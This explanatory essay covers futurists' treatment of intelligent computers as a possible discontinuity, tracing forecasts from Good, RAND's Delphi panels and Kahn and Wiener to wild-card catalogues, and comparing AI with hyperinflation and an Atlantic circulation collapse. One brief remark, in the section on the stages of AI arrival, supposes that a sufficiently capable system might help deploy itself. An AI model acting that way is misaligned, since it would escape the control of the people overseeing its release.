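# Intelligent computers as a possible discontinuity in long-term thinking about the future

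## What futurists mean by a discontinuity

Futures studies, or foresight, is the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures. Futurists look beyond the one to three years of an ordinary business plan, often by several decades, and care more about changes that could transform a society than about the business cycle. They project present trends forward and then ask what could change their course. A discontinuity is a change that takes events well away from where past trends pointed. Since the 1960s, futurists' lists of possible discontinuities have included the arrival of intelligent computers, meaning machines that match or exceed people in most intellectual work.

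Eionet's *Foresight Dictionary*, a glossary from the European environment information network, defines forecasting narrowly, as exploring and predicting a "surprise-free future". The forecaster assumes continuity, extends past trends and often draws a band around the line to show the uncertainty. Foresight, by contrast, means helping people prepare for a range of futures and influence which one they get. It still needs the forecaster's trend line, because people can recognise a discontinuity only by comparing it with the trend they expected.

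### The surprise-free projection

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener described that line at length in *The Year 2000* (1967). Kahn had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, then the research arm of the US Air Force, before he co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and turned to the long-term future. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed what they wrote in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* and found that they made only a modest claim for the method. A surprise-free projection is the most sophisticated one that current understanding of the trends allows. Unlike economists' "naive" projections, it does not treat present tendencies as certain, and Kahn and Wiener did not even think their own projection was likely to come true.

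Their illustration has a thousand possible futures. The surprise-free one may have a probability well below one in a hundred and still be more probable than any of the others. If it has a probability of 0.5 per cent and the other 999 share the remaining 99.5 per cent equally, each of them has just under 0.1 per cent. The surprise-free future will almost certainly not happen, even though it is about five times as probable as any other.

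A picture of the future assembled from likely parts can be unlikely as a whole, because the probabilities of the parts multiply. Kahn and Wiener sorted the basic trends of Western society under thirteen headings and thought each likely to continue to the end of the century. If each trend had a 90 per cent chance of continuing, independently of the others, the chance that all thirteen continued would be 0.9 to the thirteenth power, or about 25 per cent. Real trends are not independent, so this figure is only a guide.

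Muehlhauser quotes Kahn and Wiener's reason for starting from a surprise-free future, which is that a definite picture gives people something to disagree with and vary. Kahn and Wiener then wrote "canonical variations", futures that depart a little from the surprise-free one. They expected at least one real turning point, probably several, in any period of decades.

Whether a change counts as a discontinuity also depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose a machine's speed rises from 1 unit to 2 in two years. An analyst who assumes linear growth expects 11 units twenty years after the start, while one who assumes steady doubling expects 1,024. If the machine reaches 1,000, the first analyst reports an enormous discontinuity and the second reports none. A steep curve alone is therefore not evidence of a discontinuity, though it is easy to mistake for one with computers, whose performance has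 often grown by doubling.

### Wild cards, weak signals and black swans

If a town had grown by one per cent a year for half a century, an everyday example of a discontinuity would be the closure of its only large factory, causing a fifth of the people to leave. Officials who had planned schools from the old trend would have built too many.

A wild card is a future development or event with a relatively low probability and a likely high impact. The term dates from 1992, when the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, the French firm BIPE Conseil and the Institute for the Future in the United States defined it this way. They had mainly business in mind (Hauptman and Steinmüller, 2018, *Surprising Scenarios. Imagination as a Dimension of Foresight*), but later writers extended the idea to the rest of society. A familiar example is a hurricane that wrecks a town in a single day. Residents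 know it could come, but the chance in any one year is small.

A weak signal is an early, incomplete sign that a larger change may be coming. In the factory town, a haulier might notice that the plant has stopped ordering spare parts, though it may only have changed its supplier. The observation has no effect on the town by itself, and it becomes a signal only when somebody interprets it. Hauptman and Steinmüller see this need for interpretation as the main difficulty with the concept, because it lets in prejudice and preconceived ideas.

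Hauptman and Steinmüller describe a wild card as having a low likelihood, at least as most people currently see it, so the label partly describes opinion. An event can surprise the public even though specialists have expected it for years, and it cannot surprise the people who planned it. Technological breakthroughs are planned events, though their consequences are often unplanned. An engineer who is building human-level machines and expects them within five years has no reason to call them a wild card, but a pension fund that has never considered them might.

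Some futurists rate an event by its credibility as well as its probability and impact. This is because a development that experts consider probable can seem absurd to everyone else, and people who find it absurd will be unprepared if it happens.

A black swan, a term from Nassim Taleb's 2007 book, differs from a wild card. Hauptman and Steinmüller reserve it for an unprecedented event that nobody had imagined before it occurred. Futurists have to describe a wild card beforehand to make any use of it, but they cannot put a black swan on a list of possible discontinuities, because anything on the list has already been imagined. At best, planners can practice with invented surprises and hope that some of the practice carries over to events nobody has imagined. Intelligent computers are not a black swan in this sense, because they have been discussed in print as a possibility for half a century,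 though some particular consequence of them still could be.

### Whether a break has to be fast

John Petersen of the Arlington Institute, an American futures organisation, did most to popularise wild cards. His essay *Wild Cards* (2001), which he adapted from his book *Out of the Blue*, gives them four characteristics. They are global and directly affect the human condition. They are potentially disruptive, for good or ill. They lie beyond the control of any single institution, group or individual, and they move rapidly.

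The requirement of global scope is stricter than the 1992 definition. It would exclude the hurricane, which Petersen uses only as a comparison for small odds and sudden damage. Hauptman and Steinmüller are less strict and accept wild cards that affect a single region, age group or system, such as air transport.

The main disagreement is about speed. Petersen judges speed by whether social systems can respond effectively, and a wild card arrives too quickly for them to do so. A five-year change might be slow for an emergency service but far too fast for a school system. Petersen does not count the movement of large numbers of women into the workforce in the 1950s as a wild card. It surprised people and greatly affected families and economies, but it came gradually enough for society to adapt. By this standard the twentieth century had few wild cards, and Petersen thinks the last was probably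 the stock market crash of 1929 and the Depression that followed.

Other futurists also count slow changes as discontinuities. Scenario researchers use the term "hidden discontinuity" for a break with no dramatic moment. Sometimes several unremarkable trends combine to produce a change that none of them would have produced alone. For example, cheap cars, new ring roads and larger refrigerators can together drive grocers out of a high street. In other cases, a single process continues for so long that it changes society greatly without anyone noticing a break.

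Van Notten (2005), in *Writing on the Wall*, a doctoral thesis on scenarios, also treats discontinuity broadly. He defines scenarios as coherent descriptions of alternative hypothetical futures that can serve as a basis for action. His examples of discontinuity include terrorist attacks and outbreaks of disease, but also the single European currency and the spread of the internet and mobile telephones. The euro departed sharply from what most Europeans would have predicted a quarter of a century earlier, but governments negotiated it in public for years, so it would fail Petersen's condition of speed. Van Notten also found that people who write scenarios do not routinely consider discontinuity, although doing so is much of the reason to describe several futures instead of making one forecast.

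Petersen's own position allows for gradual causes with quick effects. He compares a society to a pile of sand that changes shape slowly as grains fall one at a time, until one more grain brings it down. He is also not quite consistent. He presents the World Wide Web as a technology that came out of the blue and revolutionised communication in five years, yet he names 1929 as probably the last fast and unanticipated event to rock the world. Many of the changes that futurists have classed as wild cards built up gradually, and people failed to see them coming because they were not looking.

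Futurists still disagree about whether a change that never involves a collapse counts as a discontinuity. A slow break gives people time to respond, which is a good reason to distinguish it from a crash. But people can use that time only if they notice the change, and they are less likely to notice it if they exclude slow breaks from their search. For intelligent computers, the wider meaning of discontinuity, which includes slow breaks, seems safer. Petersen himself lists artificial intelligence as a trend that could trigger a wild card, and he describes it as a narrowing gap between humans and machines.

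### What counts as an intelligent computer

The term "intelligent computers" has never had one fixed meaning. Kahn and Wiener listed "true" artificial intelligence (the quotation marks are theirs) among 25 "less likely but important possibilities" for the year 2000. Their term does not specify what a machine would have to do to qualify. They explained "less likely" as an even-money bet, give or take a factor of five, which Muehlhauser converts to a probability between about 17 and 83 per cent. Much of that range is too high for a wild card.

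Present-day writers use more exact terms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. This definition resembles the one in OpenAI's founding charter. People can still disagree about which tasks qualify and how many make "most".

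Surveys of AI researchers instead use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for machines that outperform humans at every task. An older definition, which Sarma and colleagues also give, requires only that machines carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A machine that matched ordinary accountants, nurses and lorry drivers but not the best surgeon would meet only the older definition.

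Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed a definition of AGI in 2025 that does not refer to jobs. They split human cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and scored AI models against a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and its successor, GPT-5, scored 57 per cent. Researchers can plot such scores to track progress towards AGI and look for a jump.

"Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which forecasters often translate into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Its arrival would therefore be a discontinuity by definition. AGI and HLMI, by contrast, are defined by what machines can do, so whether their arrival would break any trend in society is an empirical question.

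Even people who agree on a definition may have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. The capability exists once a system meets the definition, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment follows when people build it into widely used products and working routines. Societal transformation begins when the effects become measurable in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

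A trend can break at one stage and hold at the others. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in late 2022, but its underlying model was closely related to ones OpenAI had offered developers for months, so use jumped much more than capability. The opposite could happen if a laboratory made a great leap in capability and kept the system to itself for legal or strategic reasons. Outsiders would see no break, and the laboratory might not be certain of one either, since Sarma and colleagues doubt that controlled tests can establish the broad, real-world capabilities of greatest concern. Capability and deployment could also both advance steadily while small changes in one occupation after another added up to a hidden discontinuity.

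Petersen's condition of speed best fits the stage of societal transformation, because that is when institutions have to respond. Security is an exception, because a system that could break into a power grid's computers would matter from the day it existed, whether or not anyone sold it.

The time between the stages is uncertain. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same interval for AI. Software reaches users through the cloud almost at once, and a sufficiently capable system might help deploy itself. Either would give schools, courts and employers less time to adjust.

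## How intelligent computers came to be listed among possible large changes

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, was among the first to predict when intelligent computers would arrive. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he guessed 1978. His essay appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection of short speculative pieces, so nobody had ranked the idea against other possible changes. In the next piece, the American computer scientist Oliver Selfridge discussed unemployment caused by automation and suggested paying the unemployed so well that people would give up half the money to have a job.

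Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but one with that of the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design a better one. He expected the end of disease to bring overpopulation and cheap robots to bring unemployment, so the machines would need to give good political and economic advice to make up for the problems they had caused.

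Good also described a lesser outcome, in which machines might reach a ceiling and people would have to settle for ones that searched records, translated languages and wrote uninspired music and poetry at great speed. He thought it "odds on", or more likely than not, that no such ceiling exists. He was much less sure of 1978, which he offered only "for what it is worth".

### RAND's panels of experts

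Two years later the same possibility appeared in a systematic survey. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) described an experiment at RAND with the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires without meeting, to keep persuasive speakers and famous names from swaying the rest. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. They formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

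Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. The experts supplied most of the items. The science panel, for example, was asked to name breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and its answers were reduced to 49 items. In the next round the panellists estimated the probability that each item would happen in each of a series of periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each panellist gave it a 50 per cent chance of having happened. They reported the median of these years and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. In later rounds they asked panellists with unusual dates for their reasons and passed some of those reasons on to the whole panel.

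Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on Earth. Answers differed widely, so they asked instead about a machine that could comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round they explained that "comprehend" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000. Three quarters of those who answered therefore gave such a machine at least an even chance of existing by 2000.

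The panel agreed unusually closely. Across the whole study, the gap between the quartiles was on average about as long as the time until the median date. Here the median was 26 years away, but the gap was only 16 years. Gordon and Helmer used the item to show how careful wording can produce consensus. But they had also changed the question, since a machine could pass an IQ test without being the most significant intelligence on Earth. The panel never agreed on a date for when a machine would become the most significant intelligence.

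The panel gave the IQ machine only an even chance of arriving by 1990. Gordon and Helmer also asked several panels for the year by which they were 90 per cent sure an event would happen, and that year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50 per cent year. If the IQ machine followed that pattern, the panel's 90 per cent year would have been about 2011.

The neighbouring items were mostly other uses of automation. The high-IQ machine came eighteenth out of 25 in order of date, after robots that collected refuse and did housework and before automated voting and a universal language. None of the six panels dealt with currencies. Weather came up only as something people would learn to forecast and control, and the science panel's median date for limited control of regional weather was also 1990.

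The automation panel worried more about jobs than about machine intelligence itself. Nearly all its members considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. Most believed that retraining, new kinds of work and similar measures would prevent the worst. Gordon and Helmer listed the panels' ideas that had surprised them, including the idea that computers might become "colleagues" instead of servants.

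They admitted that their method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs and had to concentrate on what people could extrapolate from the present. So when intelligent computers entered this early list, the experts saw them as the far end of a trend in automation, not as an unexpected breakthrough.

The panel's date was optimistic but not eccentric. Burck (1964) reported in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that Marvin Minsky of MIT expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. Arthur Samuel, an IBM consultant whose draughts program regularly beat him, was more cautious. He thought that in twenty years or so businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees, but that a machine would always depend on human understanding. He considered building a reasonable copy of the brain about as likely as every American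 having a heart attack on the same night.

Burck supported Samuel by estimating that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost over a billion billion dollars, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. The arithmetic is wrong. Burck's own figures of 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections each give a total of about 10.5 billion dollars, roughly a hundred million times less. Samuel's main objection, that people didn't know how the brain is wired, still stood, but the cost was no reason to think the project absurd.

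### The split in *The Year 2000*

In October 1965 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up the thirty-member Commission on the Year 2000, which asked Kahn to compile likely and possible developments as a starting point for its discussions. Kahn and Wiener's book grew out of that request. *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the Commission's first report, states that its aim was more to suggest "alternative futures" among which people could choose than to predict. Kahn and Wiener also denied predicting any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser treats their lists of technologies as predictions because they attached rough probabilities to them.

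Kahn and Wiener made three lists. The first had 100 innovations that they called "very likely" by the end of the century. They wrote that for each one, you could find a responsible opinion that it was highly likely to succeed, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. The second list had 25 less likely possibilities. The third had ten "far-out" possibilities, none of which they expected by 2000, or perhaps ever.

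Computers were on both of the first two lists. The 100 very likely innovations included wide use of computers for professional help, partly as an "intellectual collaborator". "True" artificial intelligence came first among the 25 less likely possibilities. The bets on the list of 25 went as high as about 83 per cent, so Muehlhauser reasons that Kahn and Wiener must have given everything on the list of 100 a higher probability.

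This is consistent, because a computer that finds documents, checks a design or suggests a diagnosis can be a useful collaborator without being able to do most of what a person does. Anyone who had watched computers become cheaper and faster could expect the trend to bring more such help. Whether it would ever lead to general intelligence was a separate question, and nobody in 1967 knew the answer. Good had made much the same distinction when he separated machines with a ceiling from machines without one.

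Kahn and Wiener's forecast for the year 2000 left much more room for failure than the predictions of some leaders of the field. According to the history magazine American Heritage (2001), Minsky declared in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". At around the same time, Herbert Simon, another pioneer, promised that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

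Kahn and Wiener listed the collaborating computer alongside lasers, satellite broadcasting, human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. They discussed economic disaster elsewhere, including a major depression in a chapter on the nightmares of the twenty-first century. The book therefore covered both intelligent machines and economic collapse, but did not rank them against each other.

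### How the 1967 forecasts fared

Richard Albright later had eight experts from industry and universities judge the 100 very likely innovations. Each expert scored every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A 3 meant the innovation had not happened yet. Albright averaged the scores and counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 or lower.

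About 45 of the 100 passed. Cheap, high-capacity communication and the pervasive use of computers in business were among the best. Human hibernation, nuclear excavation and cheap ground-based missile defence were among the worst.

If Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 successes, they were far too confident. Muehlhauser considers a more charitable reading, in which they agreed only that 90 to 95 per cent of the items had a "great likelihood" of success, meaning perhaps 65 to 90 per cent. Even so, 90 items with a 65 per cent chance each should have produced about 58 successes, not counting any from the other ten. Muehlhauser thinks the first reading is probably right.

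Some of the judging was unreliable because many of the forecasts were vague, such as one about new techniques for keeping fit, and the judges disagreed most about those. No poll of other experts from 1967 exists for comparison, so nobody can say whether Kahn and Wiener did better or worse than their contemporaries would have.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field. He attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computing equipment was steadily becoming more capable and cheaper, whereas no comparable trend led towards hibernation. Lower costs let more people experiment with computers, and their discoveries helped to keep the computing trend going.

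These scores provide little direct evidence about the forecast of "true" artificial intelligence, because Albright assessed only the list of 100. True artificial intelligence did not arrive by 2000, but one miss cannot show that the estimate was bad. An event with a 50 per cent chance should fail to happen half the time, and even one with an 83 per cent chance should fail to happen about one time in six. The record suggests that Kahn and Wiener were at their best when they extended a steady trend in computing, and that their confidence about everything else should be given much less weight.

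### The catalogues of wild cards

By the time Petersen published *Out of the Blue*, in editions of 1997 and 2000, Good's date and the RAND panel's median had both passed. Artificial intelligence was now grouped with different developments. Petersen's essay *Wild Cards* lists it with water scarcity, nanotechnology and contact with extraterrestrial life as possible triggers of a wild card. The wild cards he names include an energy revolution, a global epidemic and a rapid transformation of Africa, for better or worse.

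The essay gives no separate probability for any of these, so readers cannot tell whether Petersen thought artificial intelligence more likely than alien contact. It discusses money mainly through the crash of 1929. It also treats the environment as a source of future wild cards, although Petersen notes that most people see the environmental crisis as gradual.

Petersen says more about impact. He argues that the impact of a wild card cannot be judged in isolation, because one wild card can make the next more likely. In his example, an environmental disaster starts an epidemic, governments impose quarantines, air travel shrinks and the world's airlines collapse. Two unrelated shocks can also do more damage together than apart, because the second strikes institutions already struggling. An example would be an earthquake on the American west coast followed closely by a terrorist nuclear explosion.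 By the same reasoning, the impact of intelligent computers would depend partly on what else was going wrong when they arrived.

He also sets apart wild cards that are "too big to let happen" because they threaten the planet's ability to support advanced life. He mentions nuclear weapons, pollution, population growth and discoveries that let people manipulate life, but not artificial intelligence.

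The German futurists Angela and Karlheinz Steinmüller published a broader book, also called *Wild Cards*, in 2004, as an enlarged edition of a 2003 work. Their catalogue has 58 entries under six headings, from innovation to the environment. The entries range from grave ones, such as a new plague or an asteroid strike, to playful ones, such as Brussels speaking Latin.

This catalogue comes closest to listing intelligent computers with a currency collapse and a shift of climate. It includes "Euro collapse", "World financial crash" and "Displacement of the Gulf Stream", the warm Atlantic current that helps keep north-western Europe mild. The nearest title to intelligent computers is "Your friend, the robot", but such a robot need not match people in most intellectual work. Grouping intelligent computers with a currency collapse and a shift of climate is a fair summary of what such catalogues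 contain, although none of the lists described here puts exactly those three together.

Another of the Steinmüllers' innovations is the "End of Moore's law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Anyone who expects steady doubling would be surprised if it stopped. If the doubling continued, however, it might lead to intelligent computers, and a steady trend in hardware would then cause an abrupt change in society. Albright's results are consistent with this, since the computing forecasts that did best assumed that existing trends would continue.

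Neither catalogue rests on a survey like RAND's, and research on wild cards has mostly been conceptual. Bruno Silva's 2013 dissertation, also titled *Wild Cards*, found 71 relevant research articles and classed 65 per cent of them as theoretical. A catalogue entry therefore shows that experienced futurists thought an event worth considering, but it is weak evidence about how likely the event is.

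### A ranking by severity

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, returned to the survey method for its *Global Risks Report 2026*, asking over 1,300 experts about the severity of a fixed set of risks. Harmful outcomes of AI ranked 30th over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. The ranking also included economic downturn and critical change to Earth systems, so risks related to all three entries now appeared together, though an economic downturn is a much broader category than the collapse of a currency.

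A severity ranking orders risks by how bad the respondents, taken together, expect their effects to be. The jump from 30th to 5th shows that they expected harm from AI to grow over the decade relative to other harms, but not by how much. Three risks with average scores of 5.0, 4.9 and 2.0 would rank first, second and third, though the first two are almost level and the third is far behind. A risk can also climb just because people have become less worried about the ones above it.

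The ranking reflects both how likely and how severe respondents think the harm would be, so it can't be read as a list of probabilities. One respondent may give AI a low score for the next two years because serious harm seems unlikely so soon, and another because harm seems likely but mild. Fifth place over ten years might likewise reflect a small chance of catastrophe or a near certainty of moderate damage.

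"Harmful outcomes of AI" is also a different entry from intelligent computers. It would include fraud or job losses caused by quite limited systems, but not machines that matched people in most intellectual work and did mainly good. A survey of risks would leave out Good's giant strides in medicine. The report is useful evidence that AI has become an ordinary concern among people who think about global risk, but it doesn't show when intelligent computers will arrive or how likely they are.

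### Whether "low probability" still fits

The early forecasters would have found it odd to call intelligent computers a discontinuity, because they did not consider them improbable. Good thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no ceiling, most of the RAND panel gave a high-IQ machine at least an even chance by 2000, and Kahn and Wiener's lowest estimate was about one in six. Only the later catalogues listed intelligent computers alongside asteroids and messages from space.

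Leading AI laboratories now name artificial general intelligence as their goal, which makes intelligent computers a poor fit for a list of surprises. The laboratories may still fail. Money and official backing can make a project look more certain than it is. The American government was testing nuclear explosives for excavation when Kahn and Wiener called this use very likely, and it was one of the worst forecasts on their list.

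A probability estimate also has to specify an event and a date. "Low" may be a reasonable estimate of the chance that machines will outperform people at every task within a year, but a poor one of the chance that they will do most economically valuable work within thirty years. Petersen's essay gives neither a test nor a deadline for artificial intelligence, so nobody can check its "low probability" label against events. The label no longer seems defensible for the arrival of intelligent computers over several decades. It may still suit particular consequences, such as a sudden failure of the banking system, and futurists would do better to list those separately.

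## How intelligent computers compare with a currency collapse and a climate shift

Catalogues of wild cards put intelligent computers near currency collapses and climate shifts because all three would have very large effects. The size of the effects alone is a weak reason to study them together. People preparing for intelligent computers could learn from past inflations and the climate record if all three also work in similar ways, but otherwise the comparison could mislead them.

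### How a currency collapses

Money keeps its value partly because everyone expects other people to accept it tomorrow. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Petr Jedlička, 2026), an essay on how societies react to AI, uses a bank run to explain self-fulfilling expectations. Customers who believe a sound bank is about to fail all try to withdraw their deposits, and the bank fails because it can't pay everyone at once. A currency can suffer a similar run. People who think their money will soon buy less spend it sooner or exchange it for dollars or gold. Sellers respond by raising prices, which confirms the original belief.

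Suppose the people of a small country hold 100 million crowns in notes and keep each note for a month, on average, before spending it. They spend 1,200 million crowns a year. If they become nervous and keep each note for only a week, they spend about 5,200 million. The shops have no more goods than before, so prices rise to just over four times their old level, even though the government has printed no extra notes.

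Nervousness alone can't drive prices up forever, because people who already spend their wages within hours can hardly spend them faster. A long inflation also needs new money, and inflation gives governments a reason to create it. If they assess a tax in March and collect it in June, the money has lost much of its value by then. They print more to cover the gap, and prices rise again.

In a 1956 study of seven extreme inflations, the American economist Phillip Cagan dated the start of a hyperinflation to the month in which prices rose by more than 50 per cent. At that pace, prices rise about 130-fold in a year. Cagan also asked whether belief alone could keep such an inflation going. In his model, α measures how sharply people cut their holdings of money when they expect faster inflation, and β measures how quickly their expectations catch up with the inflation they see. If α × β is greater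 than 1, each rise in prices makes people cut their holdings enough to cause a bigger rise, even if the government prints no more money. If it is less than 1, this process dies out unless the government keeps printing. Cagan's estimates were below 1 for five of the seven cases and slightly above it for Germany and Russia, and he attributed the inflations mainly to growth in the money supply.

Germany is the best-known of the seven. Its government covered its deficits with new money from the Reichsbank, its central bank, and prices passed Cagan's threshold in August 1922. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, the country's industrial heartland, and the government printed still more money to support workers who refused to work for the occupiers. From August 1922 to November 1923 prices rose about ten billionfold, an average of 322 per cent a month. In October 1923 alone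 they rose about 300-fold. The price of a dollar rose from 4.2 marks before the First World War to 4.2 trillion in November 1923.

On 15 November 1923 Germany introduced a new currency, the Rentenmark, worth a trillion old marks. The government strictly limited how many the issuing bank could create and stopped borrowing new money from the Reichsbank. Prices steadied within weeks. Savers recovered little of what they had lost, while many people with debts in marks escaped most of what they owed.

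### How a climate can tip

A climate tipping point is a threshold beyond which slow pressure causes a self-sustaining shift. The example that worries Europeans most is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface. As the water cools, it releases heat that keeps north-western Europe mild, then sinks and returns south at depth.

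In 1961 the American oceanographer Henry Stommel showed with a very simple model how such a circulation could have a threshold. In a stripped-down version, the circulation has a strength of 1 when no extra fresh water enters the north. Fresh water is lighter than salt water and sinks less readily, so if the north becomes fresher by an amount s, the strength falls to 1 − s. The circulation also carries fresh water away, at a rate equal to its strength multiplied by s. For the system to be steady, the inflow of fresh water, F, has to match what the circulation removes:

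F = s(1 − s)

An inflow of 0.09 leaves a strength of 0.9, and inflows of 0.16, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.25 leave 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Each further drop of 0.1 in strength takes a smaller increase in inflow than the one before. The right-hand side never exceeds 0.25, so at an inflow of 0.26 fresh water arrives faster than the circulation can remove it. The north becomes fresher, which slows the circulation, so it removes even less fresh water. Once this shift is complete, cutting the inflow back to 0.24 will not undo it, because in Stommel's model the strong circulation returns only when the inflow is far below the level at which it failed.

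Greenland's ice cores contain evidence that the climate has shifted abruptly before. The Younger Dryas, a cold period of a little over a thousand years, ended about 11,700 years ago. From gases trapped in the ice, the geochemists Grachev and Severinghaus estimated in 2005 that Greenland warmed abruptly by 10 °C, give or take 4 °C, when it ended. According to *Gradual onset and recovery of the Younger Dryas abrupt climate event* (Partin, Quinn and colleagues, 2015), temperatures around the northern Atlantic took between 10 and 100 years to change, but the tropics took more than a century to become wetter or drier. By Petersen's condition of speed, the same event could have been a wild card in Greenland and a slow discontinuity in the tropical Philippines.

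Today the main pressure on the circulation is heat, and *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, 2026) describes how it acts. Warmer air draws less heat out of the northern ocean, so the surface water stays light and mixes less with the water beneath. Less of the dense water that drives the return flow south then reaches the western side of the deep Atlantic. As the circulation weakens, it carries less salt north, which makes the surface lighter still. Weak mixing adds to the effect by leaving fresh water at the top instead of stirring it into the saltier layers below. In the models that reach a shutdown, deep mixing collapses within 20 to 30 years, and the deep circulation follows over 50 to 100 years.

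Every model that researchers ran to 2300 under the highest emissions lost its deep circulation. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks suspect that the models might be too unstable, partly because measurements at sea have not shown a clear decline. Those measurements can't settle the matter yet, because scientists probably need 30 to 70 years of continuous data to detect a trend and the main series covers just over two decades.

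*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest broad assessment, from a workshop of 61 experts in June 2026. The experts agreed that warming will weaken the circulation, but not that it has already done so or that the circulation would pass a tipping point under realistic warming. They also considered the evidence for a total collapse during the Younger Dryas less robust than scientists once thought, although the circulation almost certainly changed then. The ice cores therefore provide a good precedent for abrupt climate change but a weaker one for a complete shutdown of the Atlantic circulation.

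Public discussion often confuses how much the circulation will weaken with how likely it is to collapse. climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026) describes a study that projects a weakening of 51 per cent by 2100, give or take 8 points, if emissions follow an intermediate path. Some journalists reported this as a 50 per cent chance of collapse. Planning for a certain loss of half the circulation's strength is very different from planning for an even chance that it stops.

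An ocean circulation can collapse without passing a tipping point. Scientists often use "collapse" for any weakening beyond a fixed level, such as 80 per cent, and a circulation could reach that level by declining steadily as the planet warms. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, found this pattern in one model. The circulation lost about a tenth of its strength for each degree of warming and fell below a common threshold for collapse at 7 °C or more. It recovered when the researchers cooled the simulated planet. The Greenland ice sheet kept shrinking in the same simulations, so the same warming also caused a loss that people could not reverse on any human timescale.

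Researchers disagree about how soon a shutdown might begin. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) puts the start of a collapse at about 2.5 °C of warming, perhaps around 2060, and argues that the speed of warming matters as well as the amount. Guo and colleagues doubled and tripled the rate of emissions in their model and found that speed made almost no difference. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* concludes that a collapse this century is unlikely, because winds over the Southern Ocean keep drawing deep water to the surface. A study described in a Croatian news report, tportal's *Zbogom blagoj europskoj klimi*, gives a 10 to 23 per cent chance that a collapse is already unavoidable. Even then, the full collapse came on average 84 years after the threshold. These percentages depend on particular models that handle some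 of the most important processes crudely. The evidence that the circulation will weaken is much stronger than the evidence that it will collapse.

### The three changes side by side

The table compares these two changes with the arrival of intelligent computers. The entries for intelligent computers are necessarily the most speculative.

| | Currency collapse | Shutdown of the Atlantic circulation | Intelligent computers |
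|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Dozens of hyperinflations | Abrupt shifts in ice cores, though perhaps no total shutdown | None |
| Warning time | Months or years of deficits and rising prices, but little warning of the final rush | Probably decades of weakening, but no reliable alarm for a tipping point | Disputed |
| Speed | 16 months in Germany | 50 to 100 years for the deep circulation in models | Unknown, and possibly different for capability and for social effects |
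| Reversibility | A new currency can restore stable prices, but not lost savings | Reversible by cooling in the model of Guo and colleagues, possibly not in others | Difficult, because people can copy software and cannot unlearn a method |
| Who can stop it | Usually one government | The large emitters together, and perhaps nobody after a tipping point | The leading developers and their governments, if they act early and together |
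| Can it be good? | For some debtors | For very few people | Yes, on a very large scale |
| Does it end? | Yes, when people adopt money they trust | The shift ends, but the weak state may last for centuries | Not obviously, since the machines could keep improving |

All three changes involve a feedback loop, a process whose result speeds up or slows down the process. Fear of rising prices makes people spend money faster, which raises prices further. A weak ocean current brings less salt north, which weakens the current further. Capable computers could help to design better ones. All three changes also reach widely, because almost everyone uses money, depends on the weather and relies on intellectual work. These similarities justify listing the three together, but they help little in estimating how likely each one is or choosing a response.

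The most important difference for forecasting is that intelligent computers have no precedent. An economist who sees prices rising by 40 per cent a month can look up what happened in other countries. Someone forecasting the effects of intelligent computers has to choose a comparison, such as earlier technologies or the first appearance of humans, and the forecast largely depends on that choice.

People are building intelligent computers on purpose, whereas hyperinflation and climate change are side effects that hardly anyone wants when officials print money and companies burn fuel. Developers can therefore test a system and decide when to release it, which nobody can do with an ocean current. But a warning that intelligent computers are close may encourage investors to put more money into building them.

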